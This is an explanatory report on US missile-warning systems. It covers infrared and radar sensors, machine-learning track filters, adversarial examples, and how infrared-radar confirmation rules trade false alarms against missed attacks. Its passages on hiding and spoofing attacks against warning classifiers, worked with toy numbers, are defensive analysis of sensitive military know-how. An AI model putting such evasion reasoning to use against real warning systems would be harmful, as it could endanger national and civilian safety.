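# Two-sensor confirmation, model ensembles and randomization as defenses against exploited blind spots in missile warning

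## Missile warning, detectors and the blind spots an adversary could exploit

Missile warning means detecting a ballistic missile attack early enough for a government to act on it. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and large ground radars track objects that rise above the horizon. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) carries the results to the president, the secretary of defense and the Canadian government, among others. Software does much of the work of separating missiles from harmless events, which the sensors pick up far more often.

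Classification software sometimes makes errors, and a state that learned where they lie could try to slip a real attack through or fake one. The US system already has one defense, which is to look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, infrared and radar. Officials call this dual phenomenology. Research on machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) offers three more defenses: combining several differently built models, picking the model or its threshold at random, and replacing the models over time. Almost all the experiments behind these three used civilian tasks such as image recognition, so their results apply to missile warning only by analogy, and the analogy needs checking each time.

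### From launch to warning

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes a little under half an hour to reach the United States. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) divides the flight into three phases. The engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. The midcourse phase, an unpowered arc through space, can last 20 minutes. In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere, generally in less than a minute.

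The satellites detect missiles during boost, when a rocket's hot exhaust shines in the infrared. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit circles at the rate the Earth turns, so it can watch the same face of the globe day and night. The current satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), scan wide territories for activity and stare at chosen areas to catch fainter events, such as the launch of a short-range missile, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS. The scanning sensor, which serves strategic warning, has three times the sensitivity of the older Defense Support Program satellites and twice their revisit rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. The Space Force retired the last two of those older satellites in September 2026, more than half a century after the first launch, as Albon reported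 in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds SBIRS and its successor, designed the successor's sensors for newer boosters, which burn faster and dimmer.

The satellites lose their target when the missile's engines stop and the plume disappears. Radar then takes over, but not immediately, because the Earth's curvature hides the missile from a ground radar until it climbs high enough. The radars are therefore spread across several sites, including Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. This list comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, and the institute's director examined it point by point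 in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). A newer Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear entered operations on December 4, 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025).

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts a missile's flight time at eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. Satellites register the launch within seconds. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, then weigh the satellite and radar data against current intelligence and pass an assessment upward. By then, national leaders have minutes to decide whether to retaliate. An eight-minute flight is difficult because it may not leave enough time for a check that waits for a second sensor.

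The sensors also respond to many things besides missiles. Strategic Command's instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means determining whether the event threatens US interests, and notification means sending the result to command centers. Each task produces some "anomalous" reports, at a rate that staff can adjust but never reduce to zero. Hayes cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction since 2011, but this limit very likely still holds.

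In *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, written for Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, Sodders (2023) reported that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Taken at face value, these figures imply about five real events a month.

### A detector in two features

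Most detectors, simple or elaborate, reduce the sensor data to a single score that rises as the data look more like an attack. They report an attack when the score reaches a threshold.

A toy detector, much cruder than any real system, uses two features, speed and altitude shortly after first sighting, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It adds them and reports an attack if the total is 10 or more. In this made-up example, a typical missile with speed 7 and altitude 6 scores 13, so the detector reports an attack. An aircraft with speed 2 and altitude 3 scores 5, so it does not. On a chart of speed against altitude, the line where the two add up to 10 is the **decision boundary**, which separates inputs that the detector reports as an attack from inputs that it does not.

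Two rates describe how well this works. The **detection rate** is the share of real attacks that the detector reports, and the **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks. Suppose the toy detector catches 97 of 100 missiles and raises an alarm on 2 of every 100 harmless events. Lowering the threshold to 9 might catch 99 missiles but raise 6 false alarms per 100 harmless events. Moving the threshold never improves both rates. When real attacks are rare, even a 2 percent false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. On 6,500 events a month, it produces about 130 false alarms against five true ones. Strategic Command's instruction, at least in its rules for reporting regional missile launches, calls a false alarm a "false report" and an operator's failure to report a missile a "mission failure".

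A detector with a 97 percent detection rate misses three missiles in every hundred. An adversary can do little with these misses if they are random, but can exploit them if they cluster in a **blind spot**, a set of inputs on which the detector reliably gives the wrong answer. The toy detector has a blind spot for missiles slower than 7 and lower than 3, which always score under 10. It has another for harmless launches, where a research rocket with speed 4 and altitude 7 always scores 11 and sets off an alarm.

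Blind spots can arise without an attacker, and they tend to appear where designers had few examples to work from. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) describe the "brittle failure" of machine-learning systems in situations outside their training data. Such data is scarce for nuclear warning. They note that recordings of ballistic missile launches exist, but engineers may have to add simulated ones for newer or less tested missiles, and there is very little data on failures of the warning system itself.

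An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose a missile with speed 6 and altitude 4.2 scores 10.2, and the detector reports it. If the attacker lowers the altitude to 3.9, the score drops to 9.9 and the detector does not report the missile.

If a detector adds up *n* features with equal weight and the attacker can shift each by a small amount *ε*, the score moves by *n* × *ε*. With two features, a shift of 0.01 moves the toy score by only 0.02, so the trick works only on missiles already close to the line. The same shift applied to each of the 10,000 pixels in a small image moves the total by 100. Real image classifiers are not simple sums, but this is a large part of why researchers can make them mislabel a picture with a change too small for people to notice. A missile-warning filter that uses dozens of physical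 properties falls somewhere between these cases, and its attacker has to change a missile or what a sensor records of it, which is harder than editing pixels in a file.

**Transfer** is the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. For example, a second detector, trained by another contractor on similar data, might weight speed by 0.9 and altitude by 1.1 and also report a missile at a score of 10. It would score the original missile at 10.02 and the altered one at 9.69, so the alteration would evade both detectors even though its designer had studied only the first. A third detector that uses only speed, and reports at 5 or more, would still catch the altered missile. Any defense that relies on several models depends heavily on how often real models share a blind spot, as the first two detectors do, rather than differ like the third.

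An **adaptive attacker** knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Suppose the defender runs the first and third toy detectors together and reports an attack if either does. An attacker who knows this cuts speed from 6 to 4.9 instead of changing altitude. The first detector then scores 9.1, the third scores 4.9, and neither reports an attack. The defense still helps, because the attacker has to make a change of 1.1 rather than 0.3, and a slower missile has less range. But a test that included only the old altitude change would have recorded no missed attacks.

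### Hiding and spoofing

In a **hiding attack**, an adversary tries to make a real missile attack go undetected or unconfirmed. In a **spoofing attack**, the adversary tries to make a detector report an attack that is not happening. On the toy chart, a hiding attack moves a missile below the line, and a spoofing attack moves something harmless above it.

Protecting against faked attacks and protecting against hidden ones require opposite adjustments. Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 stops the research rocket from setting off an alarm and makes an attack harder to fake, but a missile that scores 11 now passes even if its owner does nothing to hide it. Any rule that requires two sensors to agree involves the same tradeoff, because someone faking an attack must fool both sensors, while someone hiding one can block confirmation by fooling either. The claim that a defense makes a detector "more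 robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attack.

US practice settles this differently for different missions. Theater warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, and the Strategic Command instruction prioritizes speed for it, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Troops who take shelter because of a false report lose a few minutes. Strategic warning informs decisions about nuclear weapons, and the instruction requires it to be unambiguous. Other things equal, theater warning is therefore harder to hide from and easier to spoof than strategic warning. Both use the same satellites, as Hayes points out, so a flaw in the infrared data could affect both at once.

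Hiding an attack also shortens the few minutes the defender has to respond. Spoofing one is harder to justify, because a state that convinces a nuclear power it is under attack may end up in a real war with it. Spoofing makes more sense for a third party that wants two others to fight, or as a series of small false alarms that makes operators distrust their screens over time.

### A fixed target that gives little away

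A detector that never changes gives the same input the same score every time, so a weakness that an adversary finds this year will still be there in five years. This makes the detector worth studying and gives the adversary plenty of time to do it. Warning systems also stay in service for a long time, although their software changes more often than their satellites do.

A blind spot can also hide a large attack. If one missile falls in it, others of the same type on similar paths probably do as well, so their chances of evading detection are not independent. If they were independent, and each of 100 missiles had a 90 percent chance of slipping past the detector, the chance that all 100 did so would be about 3 in 100,000, and the detector would almost certainly catch at least one.

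An adversary would have great difficulty getting feedback. In much of the civilian research, the attacker has a copy of the model or can send it thousands of inputs and see the outputs. A foreign military can fly test missiles in view of US satellites, but it can't see how the detector scores them. It would have to piece that together from public statements, leaks and espionage. Each test also gives the United States new data. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which has been developing a machine-learning filter for the satellites, told the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET that when countries develop new weapons, engineers have to add them to the training scenarios.

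The adversary's remaining option is to build a substitute detector and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one. The adversary knows its own missiles better than anyone else does, but it does not know which features the US software uses, where the detection threshold is set or what data the software was trained on. It would also find out whether the plan worked only after launching a nuclear attack. A 60 percent chance of success would please someone attacking a spam filter, but it ought to terrify a government staking its survival on a first strike. For attacks that try to hide a launch, this uncertainty is probably the defender's strongest protection, ahead of anything in the software.

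Spoofing gives an attacker more room for error. A failed fake may look like another of the month's thousands of false alarms, and if it does, the attacker can try again.

### AI in US missile warning: the public record

How relevant machine learning research is to missile warning depends on how much the United States uses machine learning in its warning systems, and there is little public information about that. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published in November by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treats the integration of AI as an open question.

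The clearest official account is of False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, the filter Northrop Grumman has been developing. According to Sodders, its algorithms assess dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, and sort events into real and false as they come in. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter cut false missile tracks by 80 percent and discarded no real events. At the ratio the Space Force gave, about 240 false alarms would still remain for each real event, though the filter would spare operators thousands of tracks a month.

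Filtering "without discarding a single real event" may be weak evidence of a low miss rate. If real events were as rare in the study as in daily operations, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 80 of them, and zero misses in 80 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4 percent. The study may well have used a higher proportion of real events. Either way, it measured performance on past events, and presumably nobody behind those events was trying to evade the filter, since it did not yet exist.

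It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders wrote that it would reduce the false events that operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track and still show it to a human to decide. If the filter removes rejected tracks, a missile in its blind spot could vanish from the screen. If it only flags them, the missile would still appear, but with a misleading label. The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

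A larger program, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), replaces the ground software that turns satellite data into warnings. The Space Force accepted its new data processing for operations on September 23, 2025. The official announcements from Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command emphasize speed, accuracy and cybersecurity and do not mention AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack", along with image processing and signal detection, and said the package dramatically increased sensitivity. These accounts are compatible, since a company has reason to promote its AI and a military has reason to keep quiet about how its warning software works. If SciTec's description is accurate, machine learning may operate on raw sensor imagery as well as on a short list of physical features. In civilian experiments, small alterations have done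 the most damage on imagery.

That acceptance was for the 11th Space Warning Squadron and the battlespace awareness center at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which concentrates on theater-level events. It did not hand strategic warning over to FORGE. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an official account from 2025, Sodders wrote that FORGE would support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron and its "no-fail mission" by early 2027. There are also plans to feed early-warning radar data into FORGE so that the same software could match an infrared detection with a radar track.

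In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, went further and asked companies for software to fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and intelligence reports into a running picture of space and missile threats. Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts", which use the kind of score described above, to support human analysts or "automated workflows". This is a request for products, still a long way from a fielded system, and it does not establish that such a tool would feed ITW/AA.

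Correll, the head of Strategic Command, emphasized that AI will not replace people for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. That assurance covers the final decisions but leaves open how much software, and what kind, will determine which events reach the people making them.

The public record lacks most of what an outsider would need to judge the risk, including the types of model, their thresholds and training data, their error rates in service, and whether the radars also use machine learning. In 2021 Hruby and Miller urged rigorous tests against deliberately deceptive inputs before any AI was added to a nuclear-weapon system, but they judged the methods for such tests to be at a very early stage. The Space Force's announcements about the false-track filter and FORGE don't mention such tests.

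## The US rule that infrared and radar must both confirm an attack

The United States had warning radars before it had infrared satellites. In the 1960s it relied on three large radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and England, for about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*, satellites that could see rocket exhaust were expected to give as much as 27 minutes' notice and to double the warning time for many submarine launches. They could also detect a Soviet weapon that traveled partway around the world in orbit and could arrive over the South Pole, behind the radars. The article also describes infrared as a "countercheck" on the radars, which raised confidence against both surprise attack and false alarms.

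Infrared detections needed checking too. Skeptics feared that clouds and background radiation would mask the missiles' infrared signal. Richelson (2013) recounts in *Space-Based Early Warning* that a presidential science panel concluded in 1959 that building an infrared warning satellite system was not yet justified, and that no test satellite clearly detected missile launches until May 1963. The first operational Defense Support Program satellite reached orbit in May 1971.

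Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alerts from June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that events in the atmosphere and on the ground could give infrared readings similar to a missile's. They called dual phenomenology, the rule that infrared and radar must both confirm an attack, a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system and said it had been one for many years.

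### What counts as confirmation

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, defined dual phenomenology as the detection of one launch by different types, or "families", of sensors. A satellite senses heat, while a radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so one tends to be right when the other is wrong. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can resemble a rocket plume, but it gives no missile-like echo. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit gives an echo but has no launch plume.

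Two satellites watching the same plume don't satisfy the rule, because both measure heat. An object that looks like a missile in the infrared from one angle may well look like one from another. Strategic Command's instruction uses a separate term, stereo coverage, for a view from two infrared sensors at different angles. Stereo coverage helps locate a missile in three dimensions, and a region needs full stereo coverage to get the top rating for theater warning.

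The instruction, SI 534-16, dates from September 26, 2011. The Nautilus Institute received a redacted copy in November 2018, and Hayes published the analysis in July 2026. The instruction treats any missile as a threat if it could endanger North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, interests or allies.

Dual phenomenology appears in its definition of "warning coverage", which measures how well the system could detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared and radar. The manager of each sensor type rates that type's coverage of a threat area as red (less than 25 percent), yellow (25 to 74.9 percent) or green (75 percent or more). The definitions of detection, discrimination and notification don't mention a second sensor.

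Satellites and radars can both be rated green for an area even if they can both confirm a launch from only half of it. This happens when each covers exactly 75 percent of the area and the quarters they miss don't overlap. If both are rated yellow with 40 percent coverage, there may be nowhere in the area from which both can confirm a launch. The colors don't show how much the coverage overlaps, though commanders presumably have maps that do.

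### From a blip to the president

When a sensor detects a possible attack, officers at several command posts confer over dedicated lines. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference, and Marsh's 1985 account largely matches theirs.

The lowest level, the **missile display conference**, linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska (since replaced by Strategic Command), the Pentagon's command center, and its backup in Maryland. Any of the four could call a conference over a single ambiguous infrared reading. NORAD also held them routinely when it moved or reconfigured a sensor. During a conference, NORAD's specialists phoned the sensor site, compared the object with more than 4,000 others known to be in space, and checked solar activity and intelligence reports. Most of these conferences ended after those checks.

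If the NORAD commander still saw a possible threat, a **threat assessment conference** followed. This brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order early steps to protect US forces, such as preparing bombers for takeoff.

Accounts differ on how much evidence this step required. According to Marsh, the sensor's ground station had to confirm that it showed the same thing as NORAD's screens, which tests the data link but doesn't involve a second sensor. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler wrote in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (2013) that a radar had usually confirmed a satellite's report by this point. At least one case fits the lower requirement Marsh described. In October 1979, a conference followed a false launch report from a single radar, which had detected a rocket body about to fall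 out of orbit.

The second sensor mattered most in the next step, the threat assessment conference, where the NORAD commander told the president whether confidence in the warning was high or low. According to Marsh, confidence was high if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat. Barrett and colleagues cite the same page of Marsh's thesis but give a stricter test, that more than one radar system had to confirm it. Marsh's own wording is probably more reliable.

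A high-confidence assessment would lead to a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president and all the senior commanders. Barrett and colleagues did not know of any that the United States had held.

Missing confirmation from a second sensor therefore lowered confidence in a report but did not delete it. If an attacker hid missiles from the radars alone, the satellites would still set off the first conference and probably the second. A faked infrared signal could cause generals to be woken and bomber engines to be started, but under the peacetime rule it should not have produced a high-confidence warning by itself. The worst error for the defender is one at the very start, where the machine-learning filter for satellite tracks runs. The filter acts before anyone compares infrared with radar, so a missile it wrongly removed would not reach a conference until a radar detected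 it.

Confirmation also takes time. Marsh estimated that the satellites and their ground systems needed about two and a half minutes to detect and evaluate a launch. A second type of sensor took another three to seven minutes to find the missile, and the NORAD commander needed about 30 seconds more to assess the result. Carrying out a launch order took at least three minutes.

By these figures, the president would have 17 to 21 minutes to decide if an intercontinental missile had a 30-minute flight. If a submarine near the coast fired a missile with a 12-minute flight, the president would have three minutes at most and possibly none. A president who acted on the satellite report alone would have had about six minutes. Satellites and computers have become faster since 1985, but the radars still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

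### Fast warning without the second check

Strategic Command accepts this delay for strategic warning but not for theater warning, where a missile may land within minutes of its launch. The 2011 instruction calls the theater approach "assured" warning. At that time, US ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received infrared data directly from the satellites and processed it locally. The first unit to detect a launch opened a voice conference and immediately reported the number of missiles, where they came from and, if the theater required it, which areas were at risk.

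The Missile Warning Center afterward determined whether the event was real, and if it was not, the unit that had reported it sent a cancellation. The instruction required operators to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before they released a warning message. This requirement protects against accidental release but not against sensor errors. A site commander could drop the second action in a crisis or war.

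For strategic warning, by contrast, the instruction leaves "little room for error" and repeatedly requires that information be unambiguous. Hayes doubts that this is realistic, because real-world information is usually degraded, and warns that planning around unambiguous warning is "likely often misleading if not delusional". Hayes is probably right about what leaders would see in a crisis, but the requirement is easier to defend as a standard for reports, and agreement between infrared and radar is about as close as the system can come to meeting it.

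### Two sources out of three

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, gave a less reassuring account of how NORAD reached high confidence in his 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which Barrett and colleagues quote. He wrote that NORAD "in effect" gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (what the United States knew about an adversary's preparations and intentions), and that any two of the three were enough.

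Suppose each source counts as 1 if it points to an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and high confidence requires a total of 2. In calm times intelligence counts as 0, so the satellites and radars must both report an attack, which engineers call an **AND rule**. In a severe crisis intelligence may count as 1, and then either sensor is enough, which is an **OR rule**. The requirement for two sensors would no longer apply when leaders were most ready to believe in an attack, even though NORAD hadn't changed its formula. Blair worried that a tense crisis and one false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

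There is a reasonable argument for weighing intelligence this way. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence to a Bayesian prior, the probability someone assigns to an event before seeing new evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a satellite alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If the chance of an attack is one in ten million before the alarm, the alarm raises it to about one in 10,000. If a crisis has already raised the chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50 percent.

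But the answer depends heavily on the intelligence estimate, which a crisis can distort without making the sensors any more accurate. An adversary that disperses its forces because it fears a first strike may look much like one that is preparing to launch one.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study that Congress had called for, describes the same practice as a safeguard. It notes that analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is accurate. That gives them a reason to doubt a warning of surprise attack in peacetime but to believe one in a crisis, so the practice protects least when a mistake is most likely to lead to war.

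Blair also described a more direct relaxation of the rule. In a crisis, NORAD required a positive indication from only one type of sensor, and the loss of a sensor could itself count as a positive indication if NORAD presumed hostile action. NORAD feared that an unexplained outage might result from sabotage or jamming. Under a strict AND rule, an attacker could block confirmation by knocking out a radar, and counting the outage as evidence prevents this.

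The drawback is that an ordinary breakdown can look like the start of a war. Taken literally, the formula could even produce high confidence when no sensor had reported a missile, with alarming intelligence as one source and a radar that had stopped working as the other. Barrett and colleagues are more cautious in their own model, where an unresolved alarm during a crisis is enough for a threat assessment conference, one level below a missile attack conference.

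Soviet and Russian practice seems to have shifted in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues cite a study edited by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. According to the study, satellite warning might matter less once forces were on high alert, and radar data alone could support a "missile attack" signal. The criteria for identifying targets could then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time longer. This is a sensible way to compensate for the missing second source, but it also uses up minutes.

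The relaxed US rules would make spoofing easier during a crisis, since an attacker might need to fool only the satellites or the radars to produce a high-confidence assessment, rather than both as in calm periods. They would also make it harder to hide a real attack, since the attacker would have to evade both.

It is unclear how much of this still holds. Blair was describing the Cold War, and the phrase "in effect" suggests he was interpreting NORAD's behavior more than quoting its rules. Barrett and colleagues assumed in 2013 that the main procedures had been in place since about 1975. The passages Hayes quotes from the 2011 instruction do not describe a crisis exception for strategic warning, but parts of the released text are blacked out, and a government would want to keep such an exception secret.

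### How binding the rule is

The strictest description of dual phenomenology comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2026 article on China. The article describes a US requirement that two information sources confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory strike. Sources closer to the US system use weaker wording.

Chambers and colleagues write that warning signals "must satisfy dual phenomenological criteria" before the system treats them as a credible attack. This requirement applies to the assessment, not to what the president may order. They took their definition from the 2016 edition of a Pentagon handbook. The next edition, the *2020 Nuclear Matters Handbook* from the Office of the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Matters, describes itself as "neither authoritative nor directive". Strategic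 Command's instruction is an order, but the passage on dual phenomenology that Hayes quotes only defines how to measure coverage.

A sensor rule could hardly bind the president anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that military advisers must transmit the order. A president could therefore order a launch after a warning from one sensor, or refuse to launch after both had confirmed an attack. The president may also join an emergency conference before an attack is confirmed. According to the primer, the president would join one after an attack or merely an "anomalous event", and Chambers and colleagues note that any senior participant, including the president, can convene a conference at any time.

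The distinction matters because launching before enemy warheads land remains an option. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) include a directive in which President Reagan set criteria for nuclear war planning, including launch on warning. They also show that successive administrations kept a prompt-launch option despite criticism from insiders. According to Chambers and colleagues, US policy across several administrations has been not to rely on that option for deterrence. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president with a doubtful warning has good reason to wait.

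Public evidence suggests that dual phenomenology is a design principle of the warning system and the normal condition for a high-confidence assessment. It affects what the president is told but doesn't limit what the president can order. Classified documents may set stricter rules. The 2011 instruction implements a presidential directive and several Pentagon ones, and it places warning procedures under "strict control" through formal review boards, so a duty officer presumably can't waive the rule at will.

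The two sources can also be something other than infrared and radar. The handbook definition requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles" and offers radar and infrared only as examples. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives another pair, infrared satellites and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The explosion sensors can establish that an attack is nuclear, which neither a plume nor a radar track can do. But they can do so only after the first warhead has exploded, so they can't help a president decide before then.

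Much of the system has changed since 2011. Chambers and colleagues report that by 2019 officials had rewritten the scripts for senior conferences to make them more conversational. New ground software and satellites have arrived since then. An undated set of Space Force slides, *Resilient MWT MEO Program Overview*, shows planned infrared satellites in medium orbit feeding ITW/AA and the theater system separately, so strategic and theater warning seem likely to stay divided.

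Radar confirmation may be harder to preserve. Payload's *BAE Snags $1.2B Missile Warning Contract* reports that China and Russia have fielded hypersonic weapons that are difficult for ground radars to spot because they fly lower than ballistic missiles. The new satellites are partly a response to these weapons and should improve infrared tracking, but they cannot provide the radar confirmation the rule requires, no matter how many of them observe the same weapon.

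## What requiring agreement does to false alarms and missed attacks

Requiring infrared and radar to agree lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. How much each rate falls depends on how often each sensor errs and whether the two tend to err together.

The calculation is simplest if their errors are independent. When an event is harmless, a false alarm from the satellites then makes one from the radars no more likely. When an attack is real, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Suppose the sensors have detection rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ and false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a thesis on sensor networks under attack, gives the standard formulas. An AND rule reports an attack only if both sensors do, so the rates multiply:

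AND: detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂; false alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

An OR rule stays silent only if both sensors do, so the chances of silence multiply instead:

OR: detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂); false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

Suppose each sensor has a detection rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.001 per event. (The real rates are secret, so these are made up.) The AND rule then has a detection rate of 0.9801 and a false alarm rate of one in a million, so it misses about twice as many attacks as a single sensor but cuts false alarms by a factor of 1,000. The OR rule has a detection rate of 0.9999 and a false alarm rate of about 0.002, so it cuts misses by a factor of 100 but raises about twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

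Designers can recover the detections that the AND rule loses by lowering each sensor's threshold. If the scores of missiles and of harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, a sensor with the rates above could also run at a detection rate of 0.999 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. Two such sensors under an AND rule would detect 99.8 percent of attacks and raise one false alarm in 10,000 events, better than the original single sensor on both counts. Tuning them is difficult, however, because the best threshold for one sensor depends on the other sensors' thresholds and on the rule that combines them, as Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. Designers therefore have to choose the thresholds and the rule together.

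### Two votes out of three

With more sensors there are rules between AND and OR. A k-of-n rule reports an attack if at least *k* of *n* sensors do. For independent sensors with equal rates, the chance that this happens is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here *p* is the detection rate or the false alarm rate of one sensor, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sensors from *n*. Setting *k* to *n* gives the AND rule, and setting it to 1 gives the OR rule.

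Adding a third sensor like the first two and requiring any two of the three to agree gives a detection rate of 0.9997 and a false alarm rate of about three in a million. Both rates are far better than a single sensor's, and no threshold has to change. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that a system with three or more sensors can outperform its most reliable one in this way.

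The calculation is longer when the sensors have different rates. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) gives the probability of each pattern of votes as a product of the individual sensors' rates. Adding the probabilities of all patterns with at least *k* votes for an attack gives the probability that the combined system reports one.

This matters for Blair's account of NORAD, in which intelligence counted as the third vote. Suppose that in a crisis, intelligence points to an attack 90 percent of the time when one is coming and 30 percent of the time when none is. With the two illustrative sensors, the two-of-three rule then detects 99.8 percent of attacks, but its false alarm rate is about 0.0006, or 600 times that of the AND rule. Nearly all of those false alarms occur when one sensor gives a false alarm and intelligence also wrongly points to an attack.

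### When one cause fools both sensors

The AND rule's false alarm rate of one in a million holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose that once in 100,000 events, a single cause makes both sensors report an attack that isn't happening. The cause could act on the sensors themselves or on the computers and lines that carry their reports, and the warning record contains real cases of such shared causes. The AND rule's false alarm rate would then rise from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, while the OR rule's rate would rise by half a percent.

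Testing each sensor separately would probably miss the problem, because the shared cause raises each sensor's false alarm rate by only about 1 percent. Engineers would have to compare how both sensors respond to the same events, and at 6,500 events a month they would wait about 15 months on average to see a single case.

If both sensors always missed the same attacks, the AND rule's detection rate would rise from 0.9801 to 0.99, because no attack would be missed by only one sensor. The OR rule's rate would fall from 0.9999 to 0.99. Assuming independence is therefore optimistic about false alarms under an AND rule and about misses under an OR rule.

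### An attacker who controls one channel

Now suppose an attacker finds a way to hide missiles from one sensor, cutting its detection rate from 0.99 to 0.1. Under the AND rule, the combined detection rate falls to 0.099. Under the OR rule, it is still 0.991 because the other sensor detects 99% of missiles.

Suppose the attacker can instead force one sensor to raise an alarm. The system then reports an attack every time under the OR rule, but under the AND rule it does so only if the other sensor also raises a false alarm about the same event, which has a probability of 0.001.

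| Illustrative sensors | AND | OR | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, no interference | 0.9801 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| False alarm rate, no interference | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.000003 |
| Detection rate, one sensor cut to 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| False alarm rate, one sensor forced to alarm | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |

The US confirmation rule therefore resists spoofing but makes it easier to hide an attack. A state would need about 1,000 attempts on average to fake a confirmed attack by spoofing only one sensor, and engineers would probably investigate the repeated satellite alarms with nothing on radar well before that. To keep a real attack from being confirmed, a state has to defeat only the weaker of the two sensors.

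The 0.099 is a rate per missile, though. If misses were independent from one missile to the next, the two sensors would almost certainly confirm at least one missile in a large attack. The attacker therefore needs a blind spot that covers every missile, because degrading a sensor is not enough.

A third sensor would considerably ease the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. Requiring any two of the three to agree works even if an adversary interferes with one sensor, whether to hide an attack or fake one. But the third sensor would have to rely on different physics from the other two, and the United States has no obvious candidate. Intelligence is too easily wrong in a crisis, and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions respond too late.

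### Why rare attacks make false alarms dominate

A commander who receives a report needs to know how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If a fraction *p* of events are real attacks, and the system has detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*, then

chance that a report is true = *pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

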